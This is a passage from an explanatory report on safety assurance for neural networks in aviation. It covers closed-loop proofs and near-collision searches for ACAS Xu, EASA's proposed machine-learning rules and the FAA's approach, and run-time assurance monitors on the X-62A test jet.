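These proofs are open-loop, meaning they relate one input to one output. But each advisory turns the drone, which changes the next input, and a minute-long encounter contains dozens of such steps. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still steer the drone into another aircraft through a series of turns that each seem plausible. It could also violate a property without causing danger if the next advisory corrects the error in time. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call the open-loop properties "only sanity checks". To prove that aircraft stay apart, researchers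 have to analyse the closed loop, in which the network and the moving aircraft affect each other over time.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved that HorizontalCAS, a simplified, openly published relative of ACAS Xu, keeps a drone flying at 200 feet per second at least 1,046 feet from an intruder flying at 185. They divided the possible encounters into 74 million cells and used ReluVal to find which advisories the networks could give in each. Starting from the edge of sensor range, they then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach second by second. The set of reachable cells eventually stopped changing without including a near collision, so the proof holds for an encounter of any length.

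The proof depended heavily on its assumptions. It failed when the aircraft's turn rates varied slightly more, although more cautious networks, which gave more alerts, could tolerate some extra variation. It also failed when the intruder was as fast as the drone, and when position errors reached 5 percent. Such a failure does not show that a collision can happen, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go. With sensor errors, however, a collision was plausible. Many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the drone might keep switching between them until the intruder reached it.

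An open-loop property can be enough to prove the closed loop safe if engineers choose it for that purpose. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a control envelope, a set of actions already proved safe in each situation. For a car following another, the envelope always includes full braking, but includes acceleration only if enough distance remains. If every output of the network stays inside the envelope, the closed loop is also proved safe for unlimited time. Teuber and colleagues proved safety this way for some scenarios of vertical collision avoidance and mapped the unsafe regions in others. The method requires a proven envelope, which engineers have only where they already understand the physics well.

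### Searching backward from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a closed-loop proof for the ACAS Xu networks themselves that would cover the full range of speeds in their training data (100 to 1,200 feet per second for the drone and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder). They worked backward from near collisions to see whether any encounter could lead to one.

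The assumptions are as favourable to the networks as possible. The sensors are perfect, the drone obeys each advisory at once and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A failure under these conditions is therefore a fault in the networks' advice, and a real system has to cope with worse conditions.

The search began with every state in which the aircraft were at the same height and within 500 feet of each other. Bak and Tran divided these states into small sets, using steps of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. They also divided them by the previous advisory and by whether the aircraft were closing in height, which gave 1,267,200 sets. For each set, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the drone's current advisory. They then ran the networks on those earlier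 positions. If the networks would have given a different advisory there, the drone could not have arrived by that path, and they dropped it. Otherwise they went back another second. A path ended safely if no earlier position remained. If a path led back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres), where the system is not yet active, they had found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision.

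Each set contains infinitely many positions, so Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. This leaves finitely many inputs, and a computer can run the network on each. Jia and Rinard had already used rounding for open-loop properties. Only 60 rounded inputs meet the condition of the strong-left property, and checking them takes two thousandths of a second for either size of network. The method works for any kind of network because it doesn't require analysing the calculations inside.

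A proof by this method applies to the rounded system, but the original networks may behave differently between the rounded points. So when the search found a near collision, Bak and Tran replayed the encounter with the original networks. If the aircraft passed safely in the replay, they halved a rounding step and searched again. They proved that this procedure always ends, either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a near collision in the original system.

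Finding a near collision in the original system usually took less than a minute. In one encounter, a drone flying at 140 feet per second began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the intruder, flying at 1,113 feet per second, still passed within 310 feet. In another, the intruder approached from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The networks turned the drone into the intruder's path, and the distance fell to 254 feet. If both aircraft had flown straight, they would have missed each other by more than 4,000 feet, as calculated from the starting positions that Bak and Tran published.

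A third near collision involved a much slower intruder, flying at 390 feet per second. Seconds before the aircraft met, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder was almost directly behind the drone, and its direction changed from −180 to +180 degrees. The two numbers describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input scale. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the near collision.

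### Where the proof succeeded

Most of the failures paired a slow drone with a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with only fast drones. Using finer rounding, they proved the rounded system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This required checking 3.7 million sets and took 32 minutes. The proof failed for drones flying at 950 to 1,000 feet per second, where they found a near collision with the drone at 964 feet per second. Restricting the search to slow intruders did not produce a proof.

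The speed range covered by the proof has little practical use. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than an airliner cruises. The technical standards for the ACAS X family now assume ground speeds of at most 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second, so the proof covers only a very small part of the speeds that matter. The intruders in the first two near collisions above exceed that limit, but the third near collision falls within it, with an intruder at 390 feet per second and a drone at 111.

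The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,100 feet per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 2,200 feet in that time, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) had criticised an earlier closed-loop method for the same gap. Bak and Tran say known techniques could extend their analysis to continuous time.

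These near collisions are consistent with the good simulation results of 2018, which compared average risk. A system can prevent many collisions, cause a few new ones, and still have a good average. Bak and Tran also measured how easily random simulation finds the faults. They ran batches of 1.5 million encounters under their own favourable assumptions, drawing starting conditions evenly from the whole range. With the aircraft at the same height, a batch contained about 17 near collisions. When the aircraft started at different heights, a batch contained 0.07 on average, or roughly one near collision in 21 million encounters. In 150 million such runs, no near collision involved a drone faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 964.

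### Whether the table has the same faults

Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the table the networks had learned from. Better compression could remove faults that the networks introduced, but if the table has the same faults, a perfect copy of it would be just as unsafe.

Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because when Jia and Rinard asked for the training data, the networks' developers replied that they could not release it for regulatory reasons. The 2018 simulations don't settle it either. The table had near collisions in them, but those encounters included sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders, so the table's advice may not have caused the near collisions.

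The drone that turned at once but too slowly might have needed an earlier warning, and Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range. A table with the same range could well have the same problem. The switch at 180 degrees looks more like a fault of the networks, which have to learn from examples that the two ends of the angle scale meet. The turn into the intruder's path could come from either the table or the networks. Replaying the published encounters with the table would show which is responsible.

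Dynamic programming balances the risk of a near collision against the disruption caused by alerts, using assumed probabilities for how aircraft move. Even a table with the best possible score may therefore leave a small risk of near collision in exchange for fewer alerts.

### A network with a table of its errors

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) describe a design that removes every disagreement between network and table at the grid points. They train a network on the whole table and then run it on every grid point. Wherever its advisory differs from the table's, they store the correct one in a second, smaller table. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and checks the smaller table first. If there is no entry, it runs the network. Developers normally try to prevent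 overfitting, but it is useful here because the network only has to memorise a known table.

Christensen and colleagues built such Safety Nets for HorizontalCAS and for VerticalCAS, a companion system that advises climbs and descents. The networks alone gave the right advisory at 99.65 percent of the horizontal grid points and 97.77 percent of the vertical ones. The second table corrects the rest, so the complete system agrees with the original table at every grid point. With a less accurate network, the second table would be larger, but the complete system would still be correct at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues argue that this full agreement meets several objectives in the machine learning guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator.

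Storing the errors can take a lot of space. The horizontal Safety Net occupies 4.8 MB and the vertical one 223 MB, 99.4 percent of which is the table of errors. Both fit on current flight computers, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a denser format would shrink the vertical one to about 20 MB. They compare these sizes with the 4 GB or more that the full ACAS X needs, but the two demonstration systems are far smaller than ACAS X. A plain list of the best advisory at every grid point, at one byte each, would need only about 2 MB for the horizontal system and 36 MB for the vertical one. The design's advantage therefore has yet to be demonstrated at full scale, where a single part of the ACAS Xu table might have over a billion points.

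The guarantee covers only the grid points, and the grid is coarse. In the horizontal system, the intruder's direction changes in steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can introduce an error of up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, this shifts the intruder's apparent position by almost 800 feet, more than the 500 feet that define a near collision. The advice may still be good enough, but agreement at the grid points does not prove it. An earlier version of the design used verification tools to check continuous ranges of situations, including those between grid points, but only for a single pair of speeds.

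Christensen and colleagues assume the original table is correct. If it sends a drone into an intruder's path, the Safety Net will too, so whether the table keeps aircraft apart still has to be checked in closed loop. Their version also keeps only the best advisory and discards the scores, which the full ACAS Xu uses to weigh several possible positions of an intruder when sensor readings are uncertain and to combine the advice for several intruders. The second table also does not detect an approaching collision and take control, as the independent safety system on the X-62A test aircraft does when a limit is near.

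### What verification tools can handle in 2026

Developers of verification tools compare them every year at the VNN-COMP competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools in the round that ended in July 2026. α,β-CROWN, whose main developers are at the University of Illinois, came first. It runs bound propagation on graphics processors and splits the problem whenever the bounds are too loose. It can handle far more kinds of network than Reluplex could, including transformers, the design behind today's language models.

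The benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks, alongside much larger image classifiers. A typical question about a classifier is whether any change below a set size to a particular picture can alter its label. If the answer is no, the result holds for infinitely many variations of that picture, but not for other pictures. A proof about pedestrians in general would also need a formal definition of a pedestrian, which is lacking. ACAS Xu hardly has this difficulty, because a few numbers describe the encounter and a distance defines the failure.

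Even a correct proof may not match the running software exactly. Verification tools often assume exact arithmetic, whereas real processors round at every step. As a result, in earlier rounds of the competition, one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample, and the judges could in principle accept both. The 2026 rules are stricter, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. They describe neural network verification as an open problem.

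*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate competition for closed-loop verification, with four tools and 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is a cruise control whose neural network has five layers of 20 units each. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and the tools have to prove that the following car keeps a safe distance. The starting speeds vary by less than 1 percent, and the proof has to cover only the next five seconds. Teuber and colleagues point out that a cruise control on the road has to be safe however long the trip lasts.

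## Europe's proposed rules for machine learning in aircraft

Formal proofs so far cover only small networks and precisely defined properties. A company that wants to put any other learned component into an aircraft has to offer different evidence, and a regulator has to decide whether it is enough. In Europe that regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). On 10 November 2025 it published its first proposed rules on the subject, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal is based on concept papers in which EASA sets out what it expects to require, so that companies can prepare before any rules become binding.

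### What a trained network cannot show

Aircraft makers follow two main standards. ARP4754 covers whole systems, and engineers use it to set the development assurance level (DAL) of each item of hardware or software. The levels run from DAL A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). DO-178C covers software and generally requires more evidence at higher levels.

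Both standards rely on tracing each requirement to the design or code that fulfils it. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer list this tracing among the demands that a trained network cannot meet, for the same reason as with the pedestrian detector.

Test coverage is a less obvious problem. Under DO-178C, developers of more critical software measure which parts of the code their tests have run. If a program has separate branches for landing gear up and landing gear down, and no test has the gear up, the measurement shows that one branch is untested. But a neural network performs almost the same arithmetic on every input, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage, and the measurement can't identify situations that nobody tested.

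Developers also train networks on powerful computers and then convert them to run on an aircraft's limited hardware, which can subtly change the outputs. This problem is easier to solve, because developers can compare the two versions. Much of the existing process still applies, since the program that carries out the network's arithmetic is ordinary software that DO-178C can cover. But the standards lack a way to show that the numbers learned in training produce the right behaviour.

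### Levels by human role

EASA grades a learned system by its usual assurance level and by an AI level, which depends on how much authority people hand over to the system. EASA defined AI levels 1 to 3 in its March 2024 concept paper. A later paper for Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026) also includes a level 0.

| AI level | What the system does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it and bases no decision on it |
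| 1A | Adds to the information the user has | Makes every decision and carries out every action |
| 1B | Helps the user choose a decision or action | Makes every decision and carries out every action |
| 2A | Cooperates with the user, and can choose and carry out actions | Oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 2B | Collaborates with the user, and can choose and carry out actions | Oversees it and can override it at any time |
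| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors it remotely as a safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part |

At levels 1 and 2, the user stays accountable, as with today's equipment. EASA expects that level 3 will need separate thinking about who is accountable for a mistake.

A system with a low AI level can still be dangerous. A program that only shows a pilot where the runway is would be at level 1, since the pilot still flies the aircraft. But if it showed the runway in the wrong place in thick fog, a pilot who trusted it could fly into the ground.

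### Learning assurance

EASA proposes learning assurance to replace the links between requirements and code that are missing in machine learning. Developers must show, with confidence suited to the use, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. They must also show that the component performs as required, handles inputs it has not seen, and is robust.

The process is W-shaped because it adds a second V to the one engineers already use. In the first V, developers define what the learned component must do, collect data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they put the finished model on the aircraft's hardware, check that it still behaves as it did after training, and test it as part of the whole system.

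Developers first state the component's operational design domain, then must show that their data represent it. They check the data for gaps and wrong labels, keep the training and test sets independent, and record how they produced each version of the model. These records let an investigator trace a faulty model to the data used to produce it, but not to a particular line of reasoning inside the model.

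One of the hardest objectives is a bound on generalisation, which limits how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on the data its developers had. The 3/*t* rule for failure-free hours also applies to examples. If a network makes no mistakes on *n* examples that developers drew independently from real operating conditions and kept out of training, its error rate is below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. If one situation per flight hour depends on the network, showing that it meets the limit of 10⁻⁵ for a major failure requires 300,000 such examples. The limit for a hazardous failure requires 30 million, and the limit for a catastrophic one requires 3 billion. Successive video frames are not independent, so a film of one landing counts for little more than one example.

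Developers test the model's robustness to noise, small changes to its inputs and unusual conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal verification of networks and run-time monitors among the methods that may eventually count as evidence. EASA accepts that developers will not always be able to explain a network well enough to meet every objective, and wants them to address the remaining risk by other means when they cannot.

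After approval, operators may fly to new places, or a replacement camera may produce slightly different images, so the data that once represented operations may no longer do so. EASA's proposal requires organisations to set measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations and keep records for investigators.

Many of these objectives state a goal without a method, and a method can be hard to find, especially for the generalisation bound. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools developers should use. MLEAP, EASA's research project on approving machine learning, worked on the generalisation bound and on ways to judge whether data are complete.

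### A cap on criticality and no learning in flight

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for flight-training organisations, EASA says it deliberately built two limits into NPA 2025-07. Learned systems can have only limited criticality at first, and safety-related ones are not allowed to keep learning while in use.

Under the 2024 concept paper, the basis for the rulemaking, EASA will initially accept applications that use supervised learning (training on labelled examples) only if their learned constituents contain no item at DAL A or B. An item trained this way may therefore contribute to a major failure, but not to a hazardous or catastrophic one. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, EASA will accept only DAL D.

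EASA's reasons are that it has little operating experience with its own guidance and that nobody yet has an accepted way to meet some of the hardest objectives for the most critical uses. For unsupervised learning, it singles out the generalisation bound as immature. The step from 300,000 examples to 30 million falls exactly at EASA's cutoff, although EASA does not cite sample size as a reason.

A second condition makes the cap stricter. Under ARP4754, designers can sometimes give an item a lower assurance level than its function would require if an independent item backs it up. EASA does not allow this reduction for learned items. As written, the rule prevents a manufacturer from adding an independent monitor to a DAL A function and then classing the network as DAL C, even though many safety engineers recommend putting a simpler, checked channel beside the learned one. EASA says it will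 revisit the limitation with experience.

The cap affects some of the uses that the industry wants most. These include visual landing and collision avoidance for drones, inspecting aircraft for damage, and spotting debris on runways, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. Inspection aids can often stay under the cap because a mechanic can check the result, but a visual landing system that pilots rely on in fog probably cannot.

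The proposed rules ban learning in operation because developers verify one fixed set of weights. If the weights changed during a flight, the aircraft would be flying with a model that nobody had tested, and two aircraft of the same type would gradually begin to behave differently. EASA allows a manufacturer to retrain the model on the ground and install the new version through a controlled, documented change. This makes improvement slower. If an airport repaints its runway in a way that causes a network to make errors, the whole fleet has to wait for the manufacturer to retrain it and repeat the relevant checks.

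### A cruise-altitude adviser

The best-documented early project is a modest one that went through the American system. Collins Aerospace makes a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins replaced a computationally heavy calculation with a compact neural network. Collins chose this function as a trial because it only gives advice, which put it at DAL D.

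Collins began with a white paper for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that described the network, its intended use and its operating conditions. The paper also explained how engineers had collected the data and trained the network, and gave test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, the document the FAA uses for new kinds of certification questions. The network was only a small part of a larger system, but this did not reduce the requirements it had to meet.

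Under EASA's scheme, the adviser would be at level 1B, well below the cap. EASA would also expect it to give pilots enough information to judge a recommendation, such as whether it is based on wind or on the aircraft's weight.

The altitude adviser is an unusually easy case. If the original calculation can still run on the ground, developers can use it to get the right answer for as many test inputs as they like, much as the ACAS Xu networks had a table to copy. A mistake would mostly waste fuel. A network that reads signs beside a taxiway could also have low criticality if it only reminded the crew where they were, but no formula could supply its correct answers. People would have to label images taken at many airports, in rain and at night, with worn and partly hidden signs. The altitude adviser's approval shows that the paperwork can work, but it gives regulators much less evidence about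 perception.

### The American course

Bezzecchi and colleagues call Europe's approach "standards first" and America's "applications first". EASA began with general objectives. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA chose to keep its existing rules wherever they suffice and learn from individual projects. It wants to start with low-criticality functions and gain experience in settings such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. Its first approvals, like EASA's, will cover only models that stay fixed after training.

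In practice, case-by-case decisions and general objectives overlap. Years before EASA had any rules for machine learning, it had to deal with a manufacturer that wanted to embed a neural network. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, a set of extra requirements decided case by case for a novel design. It notes that the certification specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability or ethics, and requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective from the general list in the first concept paper.

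A deeper disagreement concerns the standard on which both regulators hope to rely, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, are writing it together, with regulators on the committee. The FAA objects that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It wants developers to measure the model's expected error and their confidence in that figure, how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and what happens outside the intended conditions.

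This position is notable because the agency relies on a disciplined process for ordinary software. Decades of safe flying are evidence that the process produces reliable programs. Learned components have no such record, so the agency has to rely more on direct measurement. But measurement alone would require the sample sizes above, which is a reason to want evidence from both process and measurement.

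The draft standard has nearly the same limits as EASA's guidance. In its slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the committee restricts the first issue to supervised models that do not adapt in use, at DAL C or below. The committee presents both restrictions as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee's members have not agreed on any guidance for DAL A or B. For air traffic control software, which has its own scales, the draft's limit is one grade higher than EASA's 2024 cap.

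If the two regulators set different requirements, manufacturers will have to prove twice that the same component complies. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three such manufacturers, warn that the cost could keep useful systems out of aircraft. They want each regulator to accept the other's findings under the existing aviation safety agreement between the EU and the United States.

### The timetable

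NPA 2025-07 contains general specifications for systems at levels 1 and 2, and applies the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. A second proposal will adapt them to individual fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that public comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

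In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from stored knowledge). mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposal's opening chapters, describes a new idea called net safety benefit. EASA could lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when equipment fails, without giving credit for accidents it prevents.

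The joint standard, ED-324, is late. The committee's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the working group next meets on 7 December. Reports with supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027, so the first users may be using the standard for months without the examples.

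Predictions of when EASA will approve such systems vary widely. In Halldale's article, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects level 3B in 2050. EASA's guidance sets no such waiting period, so these dates are best read as a forecast about technology and demand. The guidance has covered level 2 since March 2024, and companies may already use it to prepare an application. EASA wrote in its 2023 roadmap that certification projects were already applying its first two concept papers through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

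### The pilots' objections

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain "the sole decision-making authority". In Halldale's article, it warns against any rules that could give an AI system even limited operational authority. It also wants learned systems to meet the same standards as all other equipment, and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work. It worries that a system operating outside its intended conditions may invent an answer without telling the crew.

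EASA replies that its framework requires human oversight, explanations that help crews recognise a system's limits, and specific evidence about behaviour outside the intended domain. The training company CAE says the proposal is meant to ensure that developers design AI systems to meet safety expectations from the start. Ryan quotes Kairós Aeroespacial as saying that the pilot remains the decision-maker when using its AI system, which helps crews compare options.

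That assurance fits level 1, but the proposal also covers level 2, where the system may choose and carry out actions while the pilot watches. The pilots and EASA do disagree about level 2. Autopilots already act under supervision, but engineers specified what they do, and a crew can learn their rules. A pilot who supervises a neural network may have to recognise an error that nobody foresaw, perhaps with only seconds to correct it. EASA itself warned regulators in September 2026 that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and told them to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

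EASA agrees with the pilots' demand for equal standards if it means an equal level of safety. If it means the same tests, the demand is harder to meet. A neural network would pass the coverage test with a single input, which would make the check meaningless, and it would fail the requirements-tracing test, which would amount to a complete ban. EASA is also less strict than the pilots about black boxes, because it allows networks that developers cannot fully explain if the developers control the remaining risk in some other way.

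## The X-62A test aircraft: a learned pilot under an independent safety system

The US Air Force relied on an independent monitor when it let learned controllers fly a fighter jet, whereas EASA gives manufacturers no credit for such a monitor when they set the assurance level of a learned component. The jet, the X-62A, is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School has used for more than two decades to test flight control schemes. The controllers came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They first flew the X-62A in early December 2022, as DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes.

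### From simulated fights to real ones

The controllers learned air combat by trial and error in billions of simulations. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that early versions won all five of their simulated fights against human pilots. The developers had not yet trained these versions to follow safety rules, and nothing in the simulation stopped them from overloading the airframe. The developers added structural limits before the first real flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

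In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. It began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from collision. Officials have kept the number of wins and losses secret.

The X-62A's software changed too often for any version to build up a long safety record. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. Engineers sometimes revised the flight software within a day, and AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, says they could swap one learned controller for another aboard the aircraft in minutes.

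The flights' safety therefore depended on parts that did not change. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and hands control to a safety pilot. The school upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 but did not change the trips. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the learned controllers "completely unproven robots", yet the school classed every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

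The safety pilots could also switch the controller off, but never had to during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but Kohler does not say how often the safety system switched it off automatically, so it is unclear how often the controllers came close to a limit. In April 2024 the school's commandant, James Valpiani, said there was still no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, as Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports.

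The programme has since spread to ordinary F-16s. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that a learned controller was flying one of several F-16s converted under a project called VENOM. The conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and a pilot on board can flip a switch to take back control.

### Acting while recovery is still possible

The X-62A uses run-time assurance, in which a simpler, checked mechanism watches a complex controller and overrides it before it crosses a safety limit. The usual form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. The complex controller runs the system until a monitor detects that the system is near the edge of its safe region. The monitor then switches to a backup controller simple enough for engineers to verify.

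The monitor has to act before the system reaches the limit, because the backup needs time and space to work. Suppose a robot moves towards a wall at 2 metres per second. It can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. It covers 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres before braking starts and 2² / (2 × 1) = 2.0 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore act by the time the wall is 2.4 metres away, because braking any later cannot prevent a collision.

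A state is recoverable if the backup can bring the system from that state to a safe condition without crossing any limit. For this robot, a distance *d* at speed *v* is recoverable if *d* ≥ 0.2*v* + *v*²/2. At 1 metre per second, 0.7 metres is enough. The monitor lets the learned controller continue only if the robot will still be in a recoverable state at the next check. At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 2.4 metres. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to act at 2.6 metres.

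Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the general definition. Let *h*(*x*) be the margin to the nearest limit in state *x*, and let *φ*(*θ*, *x*) be the predicted state after the backup has run for *θ* seconds. The state *x* is recoverable if

*h*(*φ*(*θ*, *x*)) ≥ 0 for every *θ* from 0 to *T*, and *φ*(*T*, *x*) lies in the backup safe set.

The backup safe set contains states in which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as the robot standing still. Without this second condition, a manoeuvre could count as safe for *T* seconds and end in a crash one second later.

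This definition does not depend on the learned controller. In the ACAS Xu proofs, researchers had to work out which advisories the networks would give in each situation. With run-time assurance, they need to analyse only the backup, the monitor and the physics, so the result still holds after developers retrain the network. This is why the Air Force could change the X-62A's controllers so often. However, the method can be overcautious because it is based only on what the chosen backup can do. For example, a robot whose backup is to brake might still be able to swerve around an obstacle that it is too close to brake for.

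### A gentler override, tested in flight

Switching abruptly to a backup interrupts whatever the main controller was doing. Gray told The Air Current that after a safety trip, things still seem to be getting worse at first and then slowly improve. Singletary and colleagues designed a system called Guardrails that takes over gradually. It sends the aircraft the command

*u* = (1 − *λ*)*u*_d + *λu*_b,

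where *u*_d is the command from the pilot or learned controller, *u*_b is the backup's command, and *λ* rises from almost 0 far inside the recoverable set to 1 at its edge.

In September 2024, a human pilot tested Guardrails on the X-62A by trying to break its limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the jet between them. In another, the pilot pulled hard on the stick to exceed a limit of 4 g, and the measured force went over the limit by a fraction of a g.

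Singletary and colleagues proved that this would not happen, but only for a simplified model that treats the jet as a single point, ignores wind and assumes that the g-force approaches the commanded value without overshooting it. The real jet overshot slightly. A small margin would cover an error of that size, but engineers have to measure the error to know how large the margin should be.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 of their test points as successes. Even if these were a random sample of flying, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in five, so most of the confidence has to come from the analysis. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related simulation in which a neural network flew a more detailed model of the X-62A. A safety filter, once tuned by the researchers, kept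 the simulated jet within its limits. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 the Test Pilot School also flight-tested new safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Run-time assurance already protects human pilots. Flying a working aircraft into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16s, partly because hard manoeuvres can make pilots disoriented or unconscious. The automatic ground collision avoidance system compares the jet's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

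The jet can be too low to recover from a dive while it is still well above the ground. Suppose it dives at 30 degrees at 800 feet per second, takes one second to roll level and then immediately pulls 5 g. It loses 400 feet during the roll and, by the flight equations in Singletary and colleagues' model, about 650 feet during the pull-up, so the system has to act by about 1,050 feet. A threshold of 2,000 feet would be more cautious, but the system would then interrupt many dives from which the pilot could have recovered easily.

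Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16's collision avoidance system has saved a number of lives, but gives no count. A full assessment would also need counts of needless pull-ups and of crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, the system's record shows that an automatic override can work in everyday service as well as in tests.

Avoiding the ground suits an override unusually well because the ground doesn't move, the air above it is usually clear, and the same simple manoeuvre works almost everywhere. Other backups need more room. In the altitude and boundary tests, Guardrails' backup was a level 180-degree turn. At 800 feet per second and a bank angle of 60 degrees, that turn is about 23,000 feet (7 kilometres) across, and it is dangerous if a mountain or another aircraft is in that space. Some machines, such as a two-legged robot that falls over when it loses power, don't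 even have a safe way to stop.

The X-62A's last backup is a test pilot who is expecting trouble, so its safety trips only have to keep the jet steady until the pilot takes over. The combat drones the Air Force wants to build with this technology will have nobody on board, so their designers will need an automatic backup that can bring the aircraft home or at least keep it away from people.

### When the monitor depends on perception

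The Guardrails tests set limits on g-force, altitude and the jet's own position, which standard instruments can measure. A robot working among people has to measure its distance to the nearest person, and to do this from a camera image, it first has to recognise the person. If a learned detector misses someone standing 2 metres away and reports the wall 10 metres behind them, the monitor will register plenty of room and won't apply the brakes, however well they work.

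Perception is therefore the hard part of run-time assurance. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that sensor noise and recognition errors carry over into the description of the world that later checks use. If a monitor shares a camera and detector with the main controller, a person missed by the detector is missed by both, which is a common-cause failure. The monitor also cannot rely on the detector's confidence score. Grosvenor and colleagues warn that a model can be wrong with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, and that its confidence score has the same blind spots as the model.

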